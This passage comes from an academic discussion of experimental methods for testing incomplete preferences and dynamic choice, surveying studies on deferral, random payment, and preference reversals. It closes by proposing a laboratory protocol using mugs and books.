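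The results gave little support to either prediction. Of the 48 people who faced no earlier risk, 56% chose the gamble, compared with 48% of the 50 who survived a single pick and 52% of the 46 who survived six. The differences are small enough to be due to chance.

The subjects did show the common ratio effect. In a hypothetical question afterwards, 54% preferred a 75% chance of £30 to a certain £18, and 88% preferred the £30 bet when both chances were a fifth as large. If survivors had fully counted the earlier risk, perhaps nearly nine in ten of them would have gambled, but only half did. The groups were too small to rule out a modest effect, which could have made survivors up to about 11 percentage points more likely to gamble. However, only four of the 144 people who made a choice mentioned the past when explaining it.

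This is good evidence that people largely ignore risks they have survived. It doesn't show whether they ignore options they have refused, because nobody in the experiment had refused an option before choosing.

*Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect* (Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden, 1998) used four principles of dynamic choice to classify explanations of the effect, and tested the principles in an earlier experiment with real money. The subjects violated timing independence, which requires a person to choose the same way whether she commits herself before a draw or decides after surviving it. This suggests that people like Machina's gambler may instead depart from the standard theory by changing their plans, which leaves them open to the exploitation that he hoped to avoid.

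*When Allais meets Ulysses* tests similar principles by giving the same subjects several versions of a problem. It finds that whether people treat a two-stage lottery like the equivalent one-stage lottery depends on the size of the probabilities. This design lets researchers trace violations to individuals, but subjects answer the later problems with the earlier ones in mind.

### The order and the starting point

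Experimenters usually shuffle the questions when each subject answers many. Gerasimou, for example, gave each subject the menus of consumer goods in a different random order. Shuffling stops a single order from affecting everybody in the same way, but it doesn't remove the influence of earlier questions. For an agent that follows the backward-looking rule, shuffling only averages the rates from different orders. Experimenters therefore need to record the order and compare the answers people gave after different histories.

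What a subject holds at the start also matters. Gerasimou (2012), in *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Theory of Choice*, distinguishes deferring a choice from keeping the status quo. Someone with no insurance who can't decide between two policies and stays uninsured has deferred a choice. Someone who already has one of the policies and keeps it has compared it with the other and kept her status quo. An experimenter can observe only the second behavior if every subject starts with an option, and can't observe it if none does.

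### Paying for one question drawn at random

Experimenters want answers to have real consequences, but carrying out every choice changes what the later options are worth to the participant. A student who has already won a mug may not want another. The usual solution is to collect all the answers, draw one question at random and carry out only the choice made in that question. This assumes that people answer each question as though it were the only one.

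The assumption is harmless for someone with complete preferences who maximizes expected utility, because her best overall plan is to give her best answer to each question. It isn't harmless for someone with gaps. Suppose an experimenter asks about {A−, B} and {A, B} and tosses a coin to decide which answer counts. These two plans have different prospects:

- A− from the first pair and B from the second gives her an even chance of A− or B.
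- B from the first pair and A from the second gives her an even chance of A or B.

The second plan is the same gamble with A in place of A−, so she should prefer it. If she considers both questions together, she will never choose A− from one pair and B from the other, whichever question comes first. If she treats the questions separately and has no memory, she will make these two choices a quarter of the time. An experimenter who never sees this combination might conclude that she has a complete ranking or remembers the options she refused, but the payment method alone could have produced the result.

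Another problem with testing the backward-looking rule is that when a woman turns down job A in a question that may never count, it isn't clear that she has refused a job she could have had.

Cubitt and colleagues avoided random payment for a related reason. A set of questions with one random payment is one large decision tree, and to predict how people will answer one part of it, the experimenter has to assume some principle of dynamic choice. Separability is such a principle, so a test of separability can't safely assume it. Paying everyone for a single task avoids the assumption but requires many participants. Most of the 377 people lost at the squares, which left 144 useful choices.

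### Letting people decline to choose

Forcing people to choose hides gaps in their preferences. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) tested whether people contradict themselves less when they can decline to choose. In two experiments, subjects saw 26 menus of two to five headsets. Some had to choose from every menu, while others could put off the choice. The experimenters later drew one menu for each subject, who made a final choice from it. One subject in four won the chosen headset. Depending on the experiment, winners paid 50p or £1 if they had put off that choice, and £4 or £6 if they changed an earlier one.

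About a third of the people who could put off a choice did so at least once. Of the 154 people with that option, 71% made choices that never contradicted one another, compared with 57% of the 128 people who had to choose every time.

Part of this difference is automatic, because people who skip menus make fewer choices and have fewer chances to contradict themselves. Random choices would look consistent about 10% of the time if made only from the menus that a subject answered, but almost never if made from all 26. When Costa-Gomes and colleagues subtracted these rates, the difference shrank from 14 percentage points to about 4.

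The option to decline seemed to help indecisive people most. Among the third of subjects who scored highest on a questionnaire about indecisiveness, 78% were consistent when they could put off a choice and 47% when they couldn't. Among the most decisive third, the figures were 72% and 70%. Indecisive people may have skipped more menus, so the 31-point difference probably overstates the benefit.

People who had to choose became more consistent with practice. Their odds of making an inconsistent choice fell by about 5% with each new menu, and by nearly three quarters between the first menu and the last. People who could put off a choice showed no reliable improvement. A comparison based only on early questions would therefore exaggerate how much forcing people to choose harms their consistency.

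The experimenter also has to decide how to count a refusal to choose. Suppose a woman takes job A+ from {A+, A} but takes nothing from {A+, B}. If "nothing" counts as an ordinary option that is always available, she has chosen A+ over nothing and then nothing over A+, which looks like a contradiction. Gerasimou argues that we should record no choice in the second case. The woman turned down both jobs because she can't rank them, not because she thinks having neither is better than having A+.

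Charging a fee for putting off a choice probably makes gaps look rarer than they are, since a person with a gap has no particular reason to pay it. Other experiments let people leave the choice to a random device. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, found that about half of their subjects behaved as a model of incomplete preferences predicts. In a follow-up, about half of those who had used the device more than once would never pay a small amount for it, which is consistent with a gap. About a third would always pay, which suggests that they actively wanted to randomize.

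Nielsen and Rigotti avoided fees in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (2022). More than 1,300 people compared gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb, and they could skip any comparison they couldn't make. The experimenters used the answers to estimate each person's preferences, then paid her whatever those estimates predicted she would choose in a question she never saw. She therefore had a reason to skip any question whose answer might mislead the experimenters. She also never gave up a gamble she could have had, so a rule about refused options did not apply.

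In the main sample, 39% of people skipped at least one comparison, but they skipped only about 3% of comparisons overall. Uncertainty about the odds wasn't the main cause. Among people who were sure how likely a verb was, 36% still said they couldn't rank some pair of gambles, compared with 43% of those who weren't sure. When Nielsen and Rigotti made the gambles more complicated, the share rose to 76%.

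The same people also answered the questions without being able to skip any or report a tie. Intransitive choices were far more common in this version, and the gaps and ties that people had reported explained about a third of them. Between the two versions, 95% of people reversed at least one strict preference. Nielsen and Rigotti interpret these reversals as gaps that people hadn't reported, and they point out that reversals were most common on the questions that other people skipped. That supports their interpretation, but people also make more mistakes on difficult questions, so 95% is better read as an upper limit on the share of people with unreported gaps than an estimate of it.

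Costa-Gomes and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment in which Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer offered people a small bonus for committing to an option. If the options were the two jobs, a woman could have A+ for certain, a slightly improved version of B for certain, or a choice between A and B a week later. Choosing to wait suggests she can't rank A and B, though she might also expect to learn something during the week.

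In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) use a more general test. They work out which answers broad classes of complete preferences could produce under their payment scheme, and treat any other answers as evidence of incomplete preferences. Many choices that violated expected utility also fell outside this set, so a more flexible theory of complete preferences often couldn't explain them either.

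### Announced offers and revised choices

A woman's refusal of A− is better evidence that she is responding to an option she turned down earlier if she doesn't know the later offers in advance. If the experimenter announces them, she may only be carrying out a plan she made at the start. Tests of foresight still require announced offers, because keeping A in the single-sweetening money pump isn't evidence that she fails to look ahead unless she knows she will be offered A+ after choosing B.

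*Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity* (Siniscalchi, 2010) shows how an experimenter could find out what people expect to choose later by having them rank whole decision trees in advance. Suppose a woman would rather commit now to betting on a blue ball later than to betting on an amber one, but she values a tree that leaves both bets open no more than a tree that leaves only amber. Since the option to bet on blue adds nothing for her, she must expect to choose amber when the time comes. This method works only when she has a definite preference at the later choice, because if she would toss a coin there, she has no single choice to predict.

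In other experiments, people make a choice in advance and can later revise it. In a study by Read and van Leeuwen, about half of the participants chose a healthy snack a week ahead, but only about 20% did when they unexpectedly got the chance to choose again. Researchers often cite this as proof that people's preferences are inconsistent over time.

Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, prove that data on people changing their earlier choices usually can't show that their preferences are time-inconsistent. In their example, a person prefers the unhealthy snack by 1 unit of utility on 80% of days. On the other 20%, she already feels overfed and prefers the healthy one by 5 units. A week ahead, she doesn't know which kind of day it will be, so she chooses the healthy snack, which is better on average by 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 units. When the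 day comes, she switches to the unhealthy snack 80% of the time, although her preferences are consistent.

Their main theorem covers options on a single scale, such as hours of work, where a person has a favorite and likes other options less the further they are from it in either direction. If the experimenter knows her full ranking in advance, her later choices rule out consistent expected-utility preferences only if there is some pair whose earlier ranking she always reverses. If she keeps to her earlier ranking of each pair at least once, changes in her circumstances could explain the reversals.

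Measuring how strongly people prefer each option can solve the problem if money matters equally to them on every occasion. If each unit of utility in the example is worth a dollar, the person should be willing to pay 20 cents in advance for the healthy snack, because that is its average value to her later. If she would pay $2 in advance, something other than changing circumstances is affecting her choices.

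Gaps in preferences raise the same difficulty. If a woman with no preference between A and B tosses a coin to choose on Monday and again on Friday, her choice will often change, and the results will look just like a random change of taste in someone with complete preferences. To tell the four agents apart, the experimenter has to control which options each subject has already refused.

### A protocol for the two jobs

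A laboratory experiment can use small goods in place of jobs. A is a mug with $2, A− is the same mug with $1, A+ is the same mug with $3, and B is a book. Each subject takes part once and keeps whatever she has at the end, so there is no random payment. Subjects know that another offer may follow, but not what it will be.

1. The experimenter randomly divides the main subjects into three groups. They start with nothing and choose from {A−, B}, {A, B} or {A+, B}.
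2. Everyone who took B then gets the same offer, which is to swap it for A.
3. Two more groups start with A or B and can swap it for the other.
4. A final group chooses between versions of the mug, to show how often people make plain mistakes.

The backward-looking rule protects people only if their strict preferences are transitive, and *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) finds gaps and intransitive choices together in its data. The mistake check should therefore include a choice between A+ and A−.

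In step 2, all subjects face the same choice between A and B and differ only in which mug they turned down. The table gives the chance that each kind of agent takes B at first, and the chance that it then swaps B for A. A dash means the agent never takes B and so never gets the second offer.

| Agent | B from {A−, B} | B from {A, B} | B from {A+, B} | Swaps after refusing A− | Swaps after refusing A | Swaps after refusing A+ |
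|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete ranking, B first | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Complete ranking, A and B equal | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | – |
| Gaps, no memory | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Gaps, backward-looking rule | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Gaps, status quo maintenance | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Different results would count against each agent:

- **Complete ranking:** Someone takes B over A+ and then swaps it for A. No complete ranking allows this, because B would have to be at least as good as A+ and no better than A.
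- **Gaps, no memory:** People often swap after refusing A but hardly ever after refusing A+.
- **Gaps, backward-looking rule:** People swap about as often after refusing A+ as after refusing A.
- **Gaps, status quo maintenance:** People take B over A and then swap it for A. Under this rule they would swap only if they strictly preferred A, and then they would have taken A at the start.

Exact ties could produce the same choices as the backward-looking rule. People who rank A and B equally may swap after refusing A, but they never take B over A+, so they don't appear in the last column. First choices can reveal whether such ties are common, because if many subjects had them, far fewer would take B from {A+, B} than from {A, B}.

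The groups in step 3 help distinguish an agent with a complete ranking from one that maintains the status quo, since neither swaps in step 2 when B comes first. If everyone had a strict ranking that didn't change with what they held, the percentage who gave up A for B and the percentage who gave up B for A would add up to about 100. In Knetsch's experiment with mugs and chocolate, the total was only 21, which counts against such rankings. Either gaps in people's rankings or a dislike of losses could still explain the result.

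The number of subjects needed depends on how common gaps are. Suppose 20% of people have a gap between A and B, and the rest have strict rankings, half with B first and half with B last. Half of each main group then takes B, and if people ignore what they have refused, 10% of those who took B will swap it for A. The experimenter needs about 160 subjects in each main group to have about an 80% chance of distinguishing that 10% from zero. If only 3% of people had a gap, which is roughly how often Nielsen and Rigotti's subjects skipped a comparison, each group would need more than 1,000. A pilot study would therefore be worth running to find two goods that many people can't rank.
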